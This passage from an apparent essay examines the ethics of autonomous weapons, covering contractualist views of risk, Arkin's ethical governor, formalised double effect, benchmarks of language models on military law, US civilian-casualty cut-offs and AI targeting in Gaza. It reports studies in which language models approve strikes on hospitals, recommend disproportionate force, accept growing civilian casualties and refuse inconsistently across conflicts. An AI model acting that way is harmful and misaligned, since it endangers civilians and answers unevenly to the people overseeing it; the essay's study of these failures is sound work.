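The pick-up trucks show why lowering the average risk isn't enough. Suppose 100,000 civilians live in such an area, and human soldiers would wrongly kill 100 of them, or 1 in 1,000. Robots would kill only 70. But 40 of the 70 would be among the 10,000 people who drive pick-ups, whose risk would rise to 1 in 250, while everyone else's would fall to 1 in 3,000. The robots would save 30 lives, but this is policy F again, and the drivers can reject it. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, suggests that a regulator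 might set standards that protect people in the drivers' position, or direct some of the activity's benefits to them. For example, an army could forbid its robots to attack any pick-up that a person hasn't checked.

Both risks also have to be measured over the whole campaign, because robots that kill fewer civilians per attack can still make civilians less safe if they attack more often.

### Complaints before and after the harm

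The Precaution Thesis draws on *contractualism*, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right only if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh one serious one. The usual test is to find the strongest complaint any one person has against each option, then choose the option where that complaint is weakest.

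Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. *Ex post* contractualists look at how things will turn out, so if somebody is practically certain to die, that person's complaint has the full weight of a death, even if nobody knows yet who it will be. *Ex ante* contractualists look at each person's prospects beforehand, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying gives someone a complaint a thousandth as strong as certain death would.

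*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) examines an example that Johann Frick used in 2015 to defend the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying. Ex post contractualists have to choose the paralysing vaccine, because about 1,000 children would die with the other one, and death is much worse than a paralysed leg. Frick chooses the riskier vaccine, because anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose it for that child, and this is true of all one million.

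The ex post view also seems to forbid many ordinary activities. Driving in a big city will eventually kill somebody, and no driver's convenience matters as much as that person's life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, Scanlon favoured the ex post view in 1998, but he and most other contractualists now hold the ex ante view or a mixture of the two. Simpson and Müller's comparison of *r*₁ and *r*₂ is also ex ante, because it concerns each civilian's chance of dying.

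### Why the ex ante view would hold fire

In the rocket-launcher case, an ex ante contractualist compares the largest risk to any one person under each option. The crew are liable, so the comparison leaves out the risk to them.

| Option | Largest risk to any one person | Expected deaths, leaving out the crew |
|---|---|---|
| A: air strike | 1 in 2 | 4 |
| B: raid | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| C: hold fire | 1 in 10,000 | 6 |

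The commander should hold fire, although this leads to the most deaths. Nobody in the town has a complaint against holding fire that is nearly as strong as the complaint the people next door would have against the air strike, or even the raid.

The ex post view favours the raid. If at least one person is practically certain to die under each option, the strongest complaints are equally serious. Scanlon breaks such ties by counting the people harmed, and the raid kills the fewest. Adding up lives gives the same result. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, objects that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name, and that the others would rule out all action if people applied them to everyday risks. Her first objection seems right about the ex post view when every harm is a death.

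Preferring C to the air strike isn't absurd. Many deontologists would also hold fire, because the commander does the killing in A and the crew does it in C. But the ex ante comparison favours C for a different reason, which is that the danger in the town is spread over 60,000 people. This reasoning can go badly wrong with larger numbers. If the rockets were going to kill 7,000 townspeople, each person's risk would still be slightly below 1 in 8, so the commander would have to let them die to avoid a raid that kills three.

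That refutes the ex ante view as a complete guide to such decisions. Frick admits that the view sometimes goes too far. In one of his cases, a mine's managers can either rescue Jones, a trapped miner, or spend the money on safety, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones because he has by far the strongest claim. If there were 1,000 other miners, the work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick accepts that at some number the managers should let Jones die. He therefore adds a separate principle that the total loss of life also matters.

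Rüger finds this ad hoc, since the theory's defenders turn to utilitarianism whenever the theory gives an answer they don't like. He has a point, but more than one kind of reason probably matters in decisions about risk. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) considers the conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. It concludes that ex ante contractualism identifies considerations that any ethics of risk should include, even if it can't provide a whole ethics of risk. In the launcher case, eight people would bear all of the risk from the air strike, which is a serious objection to it, even if not always a decisive one.

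### Whose risk, and when?

For ex ante contractualists like Frick, a person's risk depends on how much the decision-maker knows. Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in boxes and will either kill the one in the last box or slightly but permanently disfigure the other 25. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the last box, an ex ante contractualist protects her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the one who dies, and a small enough chance of death is better for each of them than near-certain disfigurement. The ex ante contractualist then lets the villain kill whoever is in the last box. It is hard to believe that hiding who is in each box could make that killing right.

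The same thing can happen with the launcher. Suppose the commander learns that the crew is aiming at one building with ten people in it, six of whom will die. Each of the ten now has a 6 in 10 chance of dying. Holding fire therefore goes from the best option to the worst, even though the rockets will kill the same people.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes a version that relies on real chances in the world instead of on anyone's ignorance. In one example, a government fighting a deadly pathogen must either cause a man in Florida to lose his leg or release dust over California that will kill the one Californian with a certain gene. Nobody knows who that is, but the person already exists and would be certain to die, so Steuwer gives them the full complaint. If a roulette wheel picked the victim at random, each of the 40 million Californians would have only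 a tiny complaint. By this reasoning, holding fire is much worse if the crew has locked accurate rockets onto a particular family's house than if it fires wild ones that could land anywhere. This solves the problem of the painted boxes, but a commander will seldom know which kind of case it is.

Timing also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases from Frances Kamm. In one, a city lets its ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. In the other, the city forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian when the delay would kill the five patients inside. Many people would accept the speeding but not the ban on braking, although five people live and one dies in both cases.

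Simpson and Müller defend robots much as one would defend the speeding. Before deployment, each civilian may face less risk with robots than with soldiers. But by the time a robot finds the launcher, eight particular people are in the house next to it, and each has a 1 in 2 chance of dying if the robot fires. An ex ante contractualist who measures risk before deployment can approve the robot, while one who measures it just before the strike will want it to hold fire.

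One advantage of measuring early is that everyone can judge the policy on similar terms, because nobody knows yet who will end up living beside a launcher. But an army could abuse this by getting its weapons approved and never looking again at who is in the way. The Precaution Thesis gives a good reason not to allow that. Checking the house is a reasonable precaution for the people inside, so advance approval of the weapon can't excuse a strike that a check would have stopped.

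The ex ante view also has trouble explaining what an army owes after a machine kills a civilian. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one in a million risk of being hit. Paying each of them 50 cents in advance is worth as much to them, on average, as promising $500,000 to anyone the debris hits. An ex ante contractualist therefore has no reason to prefer the promise, yet it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents. Civilians exposed to the robots are in a similar position. Even if nobody is to blame for a death, the family's claim has to depend on what happened to them, not just on the risk they faced.

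### Is a war between humans the right baseline?

Simpson and Müller compare robots with human soldiers, but that comparison does much less to justify using robots if the army has no right to be there. Suppose a country is fighting a war of conquest, and its robots kill fewer civilians than its soldiers would. The dam analogy fails here because the council that built the dam didn't cause the floods. The invader is more like a factory owner who has been poisoning a village's water and then installs a filter. The filter helps the villagers, but the owner can't justify the remaining poison by saying there used to be more. Robots could be the less wrongful weapon in an unjust war, but that doesn't make it permissible to use them.

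The baseline is also wrong if the war wouldn't happen without robots. Suppose a war would give each civilian a 1 in 1,000 risk of wrongful death from soldiers, or 1 in 2,000 from robots. The government will certainly fight if it has robots, but there is only a 40% chance that it will fight without them. Each civilian's overall risk is then 1 in 2,000 with robots and 1 in 2,500 without. *r*₂ is half of *r*₁, and the robots have still made everyone less safe. A better condition would multiply each risk by the chance of war:

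*p*₂ × *r*₂ < *p*₁ × *r*₁

where *p*₂ is the chance of war if the army has robots and *p*₁ the chance if it doesn't. (This still leaves out wars that protect civilians. If the war would stop a massacre, they may be in more danger without it.)

Simpson and Müller accept as serious the objection that robots might make war too likely. They claim only that their two conditions are necessary for a weapon to be permissible, not that they are sufficient. Their closing slogan, "Regulate; don't ban", therefore goes further than their argument. A regulator can test how often a robot mistakes a tractor for a tank, but has no comparable test for whether having the robot will make a government more likely to go to war.

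### Does it matter what the civilians prefer?

One way to defend comparing machines with human soldiers is to ask civilians which they would choose. Sparrow discusses a claim by the writer Brian Williams that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on al-Qaeda to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. If civilians really consent to the less deadly attacker, their consent should matter to deontologists. In most wars nobody can ask them, so the argument has to rely on what they would say if asked.

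Sparrow answers that such consent is coerced, since the army threatens these people whether or not it sends robots. Civilians can rationally prefer the robots, but that doesn't justify sending them. He concludes that any moral weight this preference has comes from the lower number of deaths, so the argument is consequentialist after all.

He is right about consent. Someone who gives a robber money to avoid a beating hasn't made the robber a gift. But the conclusion about consequentialism doesn't follow, because the army can offer a justification that relies neither on consent nor on the total number of lives saved. If *r*₂ is lower than *r*₁ for everyone, the army can truthfully tell each civilian that the robots make that person safer. It couldn't truthfully tell everyone this under policy F, even though F saves more lives than E.

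The strength of this justification depends on why the army is there. A patient who agrees to a risky operation because the disease is worse gives valid consent, since the surgeon isn't the one threatening the patient. An army stopping a massacre, with no safer way to do it, is somewhat like the surgeon, so the civilians' preference should carry some weight. An army that attacks without a just cause is itself the threat, like a robber, so the civilians' preference for robots over soldiers doesn't permit it to send either.

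## How can each view be written into a machine?

To write a moral view into a machine, a programmer has to turn it into a rule that picks one option from a list. For the rocket launcher, the list could have four options: the air strike (4 expected deaths, not counting the crew), the raid (3), holding fire (6), or killing the innocent relative of the crew's leader so that the crew surrenders (1).

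### Four forms of rule

Let *L*(*a*) be the expected loss from option *a*, meaning the weighted sum of expected deaths. Four forms of rule cover most of the views discussed so far:

- *Minimise a weighted sum.* Choose the option with the smallest *L*(*a*). This is consequentialism with aggregation, because any death is acceptable if it lowers the total enough.
- *Forbid some acts, then minimise.* Remove every option in a forbidden set *F*, then choose the smallest *L*(*a*) among the rest. This expresses an absolute constraint, which no total can override.
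- *Forbid unless the stakes are high enough.* Allow a forbidden option *a* only if *L*(*b*) − *L*(*a*) > *T*, where *b* is the best option outside *F*. This is the threshold view, on which a duty gives way to prevent a disaster.
- *Forbid when the risk is too high.* Remove option *a* if *p*(*a*) > *r*, where *p*(*a*) is the highest chance of death that the attack gives any protected person. This expresses a duty to each individual when nobody knows for certain who will be hit.

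Suppose all deaths except the crew's have equal weight, and *F* contains the deliberate killing of innocent people.

| Rule | Choice | Expected deaths, leaving out the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Kill the relative | 1 |
| Fixed prohibition | Raid | 3 |
| Threshold of *T* = 1,000 lives | Raid | 3 |
| Risk limit of *r* = 10% | Hold fire | 6 |

Killing the relative would save only two more lives than the raid, far below the threshold. The risk limit rules out the raid as well, because each person next door would have a 12.5% chance of dying. With a limit of 15%, the machine would choose the raid.

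All three duty-based rules still use *L*(*a*) to choose among the options that remain, because a duty not to kill innocent people doesn't determine which of two permitted attacks is better. Whether a machine is consequentialist therefore depends on which options the programmer has removed beforehand, not on whether the code includes a minimising step.

The programmer also needs a default for when the rule excludes every attack, and the obvious one is to hold fire. A programmer who chooses that default is also making a moral choice, by treating killing as worse than letting die. The risk limit counts only people the attack would kill, so the machine would hold fire even if the crew were about to destroy a house with a family inside.

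### The ethical governor

Arkin's case for autonomous weapons depended on someone being able to build rules like these into a weapon. In 2009 he, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a prototype called the *ethical governor*, which they had tested on a simulated drone. They took the name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. One part of the drone's software proposed an attack, and the governor then checked it in four steps:

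1. It compared the situation with a list of prohibitions taken from the law of war and the orders for the mission. Each was a logical statement, such as "the target is identified AND the target is near a cultural landmark". If any of these statements was true, the governor blocked the attack.
2. It looked for an obligation to attack, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If it found none, the drone didn't fire.
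3. It searched through the available weapons and release positions for the one that would do the least harm. It calculated this "in a utilitarian manner", from the damage to buildings and the casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops.
4. It used a table to check whether the remaining harm to civilians and their property was acceptable, given how much the target mattered.

| Military necessity | No civilian harm | Low | Medium | High |
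|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The values were hypothetical, and levels 3 and 4 allow exactly the same harm.

In one simulation the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, a crowded apartment building on another and a parked taxi nearby. The necessity level was 2. The governor found a drop point that would spare both buildings, and it approved the attack even though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

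The prohibitions work like duties. The governor checks them before it counts any casualties, so no military gain can justify hitting the hospital. But the people in the apartment building are just as innocent as the patients, and only the table protects them. If the commander had rated the convoy at level 5, the governor could have approved an attack that destroyed the apartment building, provided it found no way to hit the convoy with less harm. Changing a prohibition based on the law of war required special "two-key" permission, but the necessity level was an ordinary mission setting.

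So the governor mixes the two views. A deontologist will dislike level 5, which sets no upper limit on civilian deaths as long as they are side effects. A defender could reply that the table is a crude version of the legal rule of proportionality, which has no fixed upper limit either. A consequentialist will object that the governor never estimates what happens if the drone doesn't fire. In the rocket-launcher case, the six townspeople would affect its decision only if the commander considered them when choosing the necessity level.

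As Zając points out, the table has the same weakness as Wright's nine-box grid, since people can disagree about what counts as "medium" or "high". Nallur (2020) wrote in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that no known governor could work out whether an attack was proportionate. Arkin's governor estimated the harm and then looked up an answer that people had already written down, so it didn't really work out proportionality itself.

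### Judgments that people make beforehand

Zając thinks people should make these judgments beforehand, and he makes three proposals, which an army could combine.

The most cautious option is to use autonomous weapons only where they would do no more than negligible harm to civilians. This would still allow nearly all fighting in the air, most fighting at sea, and some in deserts, jungles and polar regions. An aircraft could fly itself over an empty sea and hand control back to a person near a town. The machine then needs no rule for weighing civilian lives, but it must correctly detect whether civilians are nearby.

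For an attack on a specific target, a commander would set the limit on civilian deaths before the machine leaves, but the judgment behind that limit will eventually go out of date. A railway line that matters to the enemy today will probably still matter tomorrow, while a building may stop being essential to the enemy's defence within an hour.

Zając's most controversial proposal is to give each type of target a "price tag". Amoroso rejects the idea, and the legal scholar Markus Wagner objects that nobody can know in advance what destroying a radar station at a particular moment is worth. Zając answers that a few hours' notice is often enough, since otherwise armies couldn't use torpedoes or artillery, which take time to reach their targets. When valuing a tank as a target, commanders would count only the advantage that destroying one almost always brings. The machine would ignore any extra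 advantage, so it should attack less often than a soldier who could see the whole situation.

But ignoring the extra advantage isn't always more humane. Suppose the limit for a rocket launcher is 2 civilian deaths, and an air strike on it would kill 4. The machine rejects the strike whether the launcher is parked with no rockets or about to fire on the town. In the second case, it protects the people near the launcher but leaves the townspeople in danger. The machine can also make the opposite mistake and destroy an abandoned tank, killing civilians for almost no gain. Zając accepts that this will happen and says commanders must allow for it when they set the limit.

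He compares these limits to the formulas that health officials used to distribute COVID vaccines, which few people would have wanted local doctors to replace with their own intuition. The comparison is a good argument for consistency. But officials used the vaccine formulas to choose who got help first, while a limit on civilian deaths sets how many people an army may kill, many of whom have no say in it.

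### Automating double effect

A list of forbidden acts can't easily express the doctrine of double effect, which depends on the role a death plays in a plan. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned the doctrine into logical formulas that a computer can check. An action passes if it meets these conditions:

1. The act itself isn't forbidden.
2. The good effects outweigh the bad ones by more than a set amount, *γ*.
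3. The agent intends at least one good effect and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects aren't a means to the good ones.

The program tests the last condition by deleting every statement about the people or things involved in the bad effect, then checking whether the good effect still follows. If it doesn't, the bad effect was a means to the good one. This is a formal version of asking whether the air strike would still work if the house next door were empty.

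Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried the program on two cases in which a trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing someone in front of it. Each death counted as −1, and *γ* was 0.5. Both actions had the same total, but the program approved the switch and rejected the push because the push failed the last condition.

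For the launcher, suppose that the crew's deaths count for nothing, *γ* is 1 and the commander intends only to save the town. The air strike saves 6 people and kills 4, a net gain of 2, so it passes. Killing the crew leader's relative has a net gain of 5 but fails, because it uses the relative to make the crew surrender. The raid also passes, but the four conditions give the commander no reason to prefer it to the air strike. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also state a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act and that the act is unavoidable. This might rule out the air strike when a raid is possible, but it is so hard to formalise that they left it for later work.

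The deletion test is clever, but its result can depend on how the programmer describes the bad effect. Its inventors say that it still works when the good and bad effects involve the same object, though it becomes less intuitive. But in the launcher case it can give the wrong answer. If the programmer describes the bad effect as "the house beside the launcher collapses", the program deletes the launcher as well as the house. It can then no longer show that the strike destroys the launcher, so it wrongly treats the collapse of the house as a means. If the programmer had written "house 12 collapses", the strike would have passed.

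The program also needs a value for each effect, a list of forbidden acts, a model of what causes what, and the system's intentions. The 2017 version couldn't handle uncertainty, so it couldn't use a figure like "4 of the 8, on average". Intentions are even harder to supply. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say nobody can verify a complete black box this way. An inspector could ask the system what it intends, but would then have to trust its answer.

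*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applied the same logic to a gun that locks itself. In one simulation, the program locked a murderer's rifle. In the other, it let a police officer shoot the murderer to save four colleagues. Each proof took about three seconds or less on a laptop. But the software would need to determine what the person holding the gun intends, which is much harder on a real street than producing the proof.

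### Can a duty become a number?

Some philosophers claim that any duty-based theory can be restated as a ranking of outcomes. They call this *consequentializing*. They include the act itself in the description of the outcome, so that "one person dies because the machine murdered her" ranks as worse than "one person dies". A programmer would do this by adding a penalty, *M*, for each forbidden killing.

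With the penalty, killing the relative has a loss of 1 + *M*, and the raid has a loss of 3. If *M* is more than 2, a machine that minimises loss will choose the raid. With *M* = 1,000, it makes the same choice as the threshold rule with *T* = 1,000, however many people are in danger. So the claim is correct for threshold views about a single killing.

An absolute duty not to kill the innocent is harder to restate as a penalty. If the penalty is finite, a large enough disaster will outweigh it. An infinite penalty doesn't help, because no machine can be completely certain that its target isn't innocent. Even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite, so a shot that is almost certainly lawful gets the same score as one that is almost certainly murder.

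Penalties also add up, which causes trouble in the case of the programmer whose error will make five drones kill five civilians tomorrow unless she makes a sixth drone kill someone today. Letting the five killings happen gives a total loss of 5 + 5*M*, while killing the sixth person gives 1 + *M*. A larger penalty therefore strengthens the case for the killing it was supposed to prevent. To keep the duty, she has to penalise only the killing that she would order now. In a swarm where each drone decides for itself, she could penalise each drone only for its own killings. Drone A would then rank "A kills one person" below "B kills five", while drone B would rank them the other way round.

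She can write that code, but it loses much of consequentialism's appeal, because drone A and drone B no longer share a single best outcome. She also can't use the ranking to find out what is wrong, because she had to know that before she could decide what to penalise.

Intentions cause a similar problem. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs. The cars have the same options and utilities, but only the one without that desire satisfies the doctrine of double effect. A consequentializer can include the car's desire in the outcome, but then the program needs information about the car's intentions, just as the logical version did.

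Assigning numerical values also creates a practical risk. Nallur describes a small humanoid robot that Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield programmed with science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Every few seconds, the robot predicted the results of its plans. Harming a human had the largest negative value, disobeying an order a smaller one, and damaging itself the smallest. Nallur warns that a single typing error in those values could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

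A list of prohibitions can also contain mistakes, but they are easier to find. When Arkin's governor blocked an attack, it reported which prohibition was responsible. A machine that minimises a sum can report only that one total was smaller than another. If it kills an innocent person because the stakes were high enough, it scores the overall result as good. Unless the program records the penalty separately, nothing shows that the army has wronged someone and owes the family an explanation.

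### Rules in plain English

Arkin's governor needed a logical formula for every prohibition. A language model can take instructions in ordinary words, such as "do not attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive". That makes duties much easier to write down, but someone has to find out how the model applies "excessive".

One way is to test models on the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military law and ethics regulations. The best scored 95.4%, and most scored above 90%, although many were small or already old. One question describes an attack that would kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm isn't excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without being able to judge whether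 15 deaths would be excessive.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that judgment. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names changed, and asked what to do. They measured how often the models' recommendations stayed within the legal limits.

| Model | Recommendations that respected the law |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
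| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (small enough for a laptop) | 31.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, compressed to run faster | 7.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, more than any other kind. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are legally protected. The models that most often failed to mention a legal limit also broke the law most often, so Li and colleagues think the main problem is failing to recognize the limit rather than recognizing and ignoring it. If they are right, adding a governor would help less than hoped, because a rule against attacking hospitals won't work if the governor relies on the same model to identify them.

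The scores depend on a rule that people wrote. Three experts in military law turned proportionality into a checklist, and three AI models used it to grade the answers. The graders were also among the nine models tested. A score of 92% means that a model's answers mostly met the checklist, as the three graders applied it. The lawyers had to decide what counts as excessive, just as Arkin and his colleagues did when they filled in their table.

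Models given the same instructions accept different amounts of harm. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three models command countries in 90 simulated crises. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per crisis, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The models' average score for accepted civilian casualties also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These models are now out of date, but Drinkall's main conclusion doesn't depend on them. An army that picks a model also picks how much civilian harm to tolerate, along with any weights the model gives to different nationalities, even if nobody wrote those down.

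Writing these views into machines is already a practical problem. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) reports that militaries have built language models into their work in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, with human oversight that is often mostly nominal.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is funding a programme called ASIMOV to develop a benchmark for such systems, rather than rules for weapons to follow. One of the teams comes from Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* says the researchers will generate many versions of a military scenario, from ethically easy to ethically hard, and develop ways to judge how well autonomous systems handle them.

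Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* argues that only a human being can judge whether force is proportionate. A benchmark could be useful even if that is true, because an army could use it to show that a machine isn't fit to make that judgment. A more serious worry is that the benchmark might reward obedience. DARPA's *ASIMOV approaches* calls adherence to the commander's intent a key facet of the programme. If a high score partly measures obedience, a machine could earn one by faithfully carrying out a callous plan.

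### Has AI overtaken Sparrow's doubt?

In 2016 Sparrow doubted that any computer without human-level general intelligence could judge context well enough to fight lawfully. For example, men in some places carry rifles as a matter of honour, an old tank may be in a playground for children to climb on, and a warship holed below the waterline may look normal on radar although its whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. He also thought Arkin's governor relied on an impoverished idea of ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority.

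This doubt is now largely out of date when an AI is reasoning about a situation that someone has described in words. The best models in the *WARBENCH* test respected the law in about nine cases out of ten without a complete list of rules, and stronger models have come out since. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* is by a writer who had a similar change of mind and now thinks it should be possible to train an AI to act ethically, more easily at sea than in a crowded city.

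Sparrow's doubt is still reasonable for a weapon that has to find out the facts for itself. In the same test, the models made much worse decisions when Li and colleagues removed parts of the description, and a drone over a town never has complete information. Even with complete information, Claude Opus 4.6's decision-quality score fell from 0.94 in open country to 0.80 in cities, which fits Sparrow's view that some places are much easier than others. The small models that can run on cheap hardware did so badly that his doubt fully applied to them in early 2026, though small models are improving quickly too.

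Sparrow also argued that ethics is about meaning. He thought that understanding why murder is a great evil requires the moral and emotional responses that surround it, which no set of rules captures. Test scores can't settle that, because he would say a machine might give all the right answers without understanding them, though right answers are enough for someone who cares only about whom the machine kills.

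Some engineers want machines to act alone in easy cases and call a person in hard ones. Sparrow replied that recognising a hard case takes as much moral judgment as resolving it, so a machine that can't resolve hard cases can't recognise them either. The refusals in the *WARBENCH* test give his argument some support. The three closed commercial models refused to answer scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused the ones from the former Soviet Union, which were just as violent and morally difficult. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but still broke the law more often when it did answer.

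A refusal isn't quite the same as asking for help, and engineers could train a model to recognise hard cases. Until someone shows that this works, it would be safer to use a simpler rule that doesn't depend on the model's judgment, such as referring every attack within 200 metres of a house to a human officer. The decision about the launcher would then always go to an officer, as long as the house was on the map.

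## How do armed forces set the number of civilian deaths they will accept?

When an officer is deciding whether to attack the rocket launcher, staff estimate how many civilians the air strike would kill. A superior has often decided beforehand how high that estimate can be before the officer needs permission to attack.

### Estimating the harm

In the American method, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a 2009 instruction, planners estimate casualties last. They first confirm the target, then check whether any civilian buildings are within reach of the blast. If so, they look for a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another direction of attack that would spare the buildings. If that isn't enough, they multiply the number of people likely to be in the affected buildings at that hour by the share the weapon would probably hit. For the house next to the launcher, that gives 8 × ½ = 4 casualties.

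It is often harder to estimate how many people are inside a target than to estimate the effects of the blast. Just Security's *Avoiding collateral damage on the battlefield* suggests sending a drone to watch the target beforehand and a second one to look for passers-by while the first guides the weapon, though this requires time and spare drones.

Just Security also describes a method the Israeli army used in Gaza that took less work. The army divided the territory into 620 sectors and estimated what share of residents remained in each by comparing phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels. It then assumed that every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate, so if half the residents had left, a building that used to house ten people counted as having five. The army typically didn't watch a home to see who was there before bombing it.

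But families tend to leave or stay together. Suppose half of the ten-person houses in a sector are empty and half are full. An estimate of five people per house would be right on average but wrong for every house. With a limit of seven civilian deaths, the army could bomb all the houses, including the full ones, where ten people might die.

### American cut-offs

The US military calls a civilian casualty cut-off the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, or NCV. A strike above the NCV can still go ahead if senior leaders approve, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*.

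The New York Times reported in July 2003 that, during the invasion of Iraq that year, air commanders needed the approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed over 50 such strikes, and he approved every one. The rule may still have discouraged officers from proposing others.

The cut-off later varied by country. According to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017), it was zero in Afghanistan because civilian deaths damaged relations with the Afghan government. It was higher in Iraq and Syria because the Pentagon saw the Islamic State group, which it was fighting there, as a greater threat. Neither reason concerns how much an Afghan or a Syrian has to lose by dying.

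The cut-off value also changed during the campaign against the Islamic State group. BuzzFeed News found "NCV = 0" in an official report on a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, which had violated that standard by killing civilians. A cut-off of zero therefore limits the deaths planners may expect, but doesn't guarantee that no civilians will die. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reports that the Pentagon then raised its tolerance for civilian casualties as it tried to retake cities. Defence officials told USA Today that in some areas commanders could now approve a strike that put ten civilians at risk.

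The Pentagon removed the cut-off for civilian deaths from its doctrine in 2018. Defense Daily says the change attracted little attention, and officials later discussed whether to bring the cut-off back. No figure for the 2026 war against Iran appears to be public.

Critics have called the cut-off itself a war crime. In *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, Graham (2018) replies that they ignore what prosecutors must prove about a commander's state of mind. He seems right that writing down a number isn't a crime, but a strike that stays under the number can still be unlawful. Killing nine civilians to destroy one parked truck, for example, could be disproportionate even with a cut-off of ten.

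### Gaza

The best-known claims about AI and permitted civilian deaths come from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army knew from a sample that about 10% of its identifications were wrong.

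These officers said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and that it had several times accepted more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander.

Lavender was a decision-support system, since people ordered and carried out the strikes. But one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man. People also set the limits on civilian deaths, and the software gave officers far more targets to which they could apply those limits.

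The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts assessed each target individually, along with the expected harm to civilians.

The New York Times reported similar limits in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. An order on 7 October 2023, the day Hamas attacked Israel, let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was an ordinary fighter. In earlier wars with Hamas, the limit had often been zero and rarely reached ten. The army tightened the rules that November but left them looser than before the war. It acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed and said its methods were lawful. The dispute is therefore mainly about what Lavender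 did, and much less about whether the limit rose.

Before the war in Gaza, the Israeli army's best-known precaution was the "roof knock", a small explosion on a building to warn residents that a larger bomb was coming. The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) notes that many residents may not have understood the warning.

A strike on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 gives some idea of the higher limits. Israel said the strike killed a Hamas battalion commander. Airwars, a monitoring group cited in Lawfare's legal analysis of the attack, counted at least 126 dead civilians, 69 of them children.

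### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026).

Counts of the dead at Minab differ. UN investigators cite the Minab prosecutor's figure of 156, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) breaks the same total down into 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), relaying Iranian state television, gives 168 dead, including 123 children.

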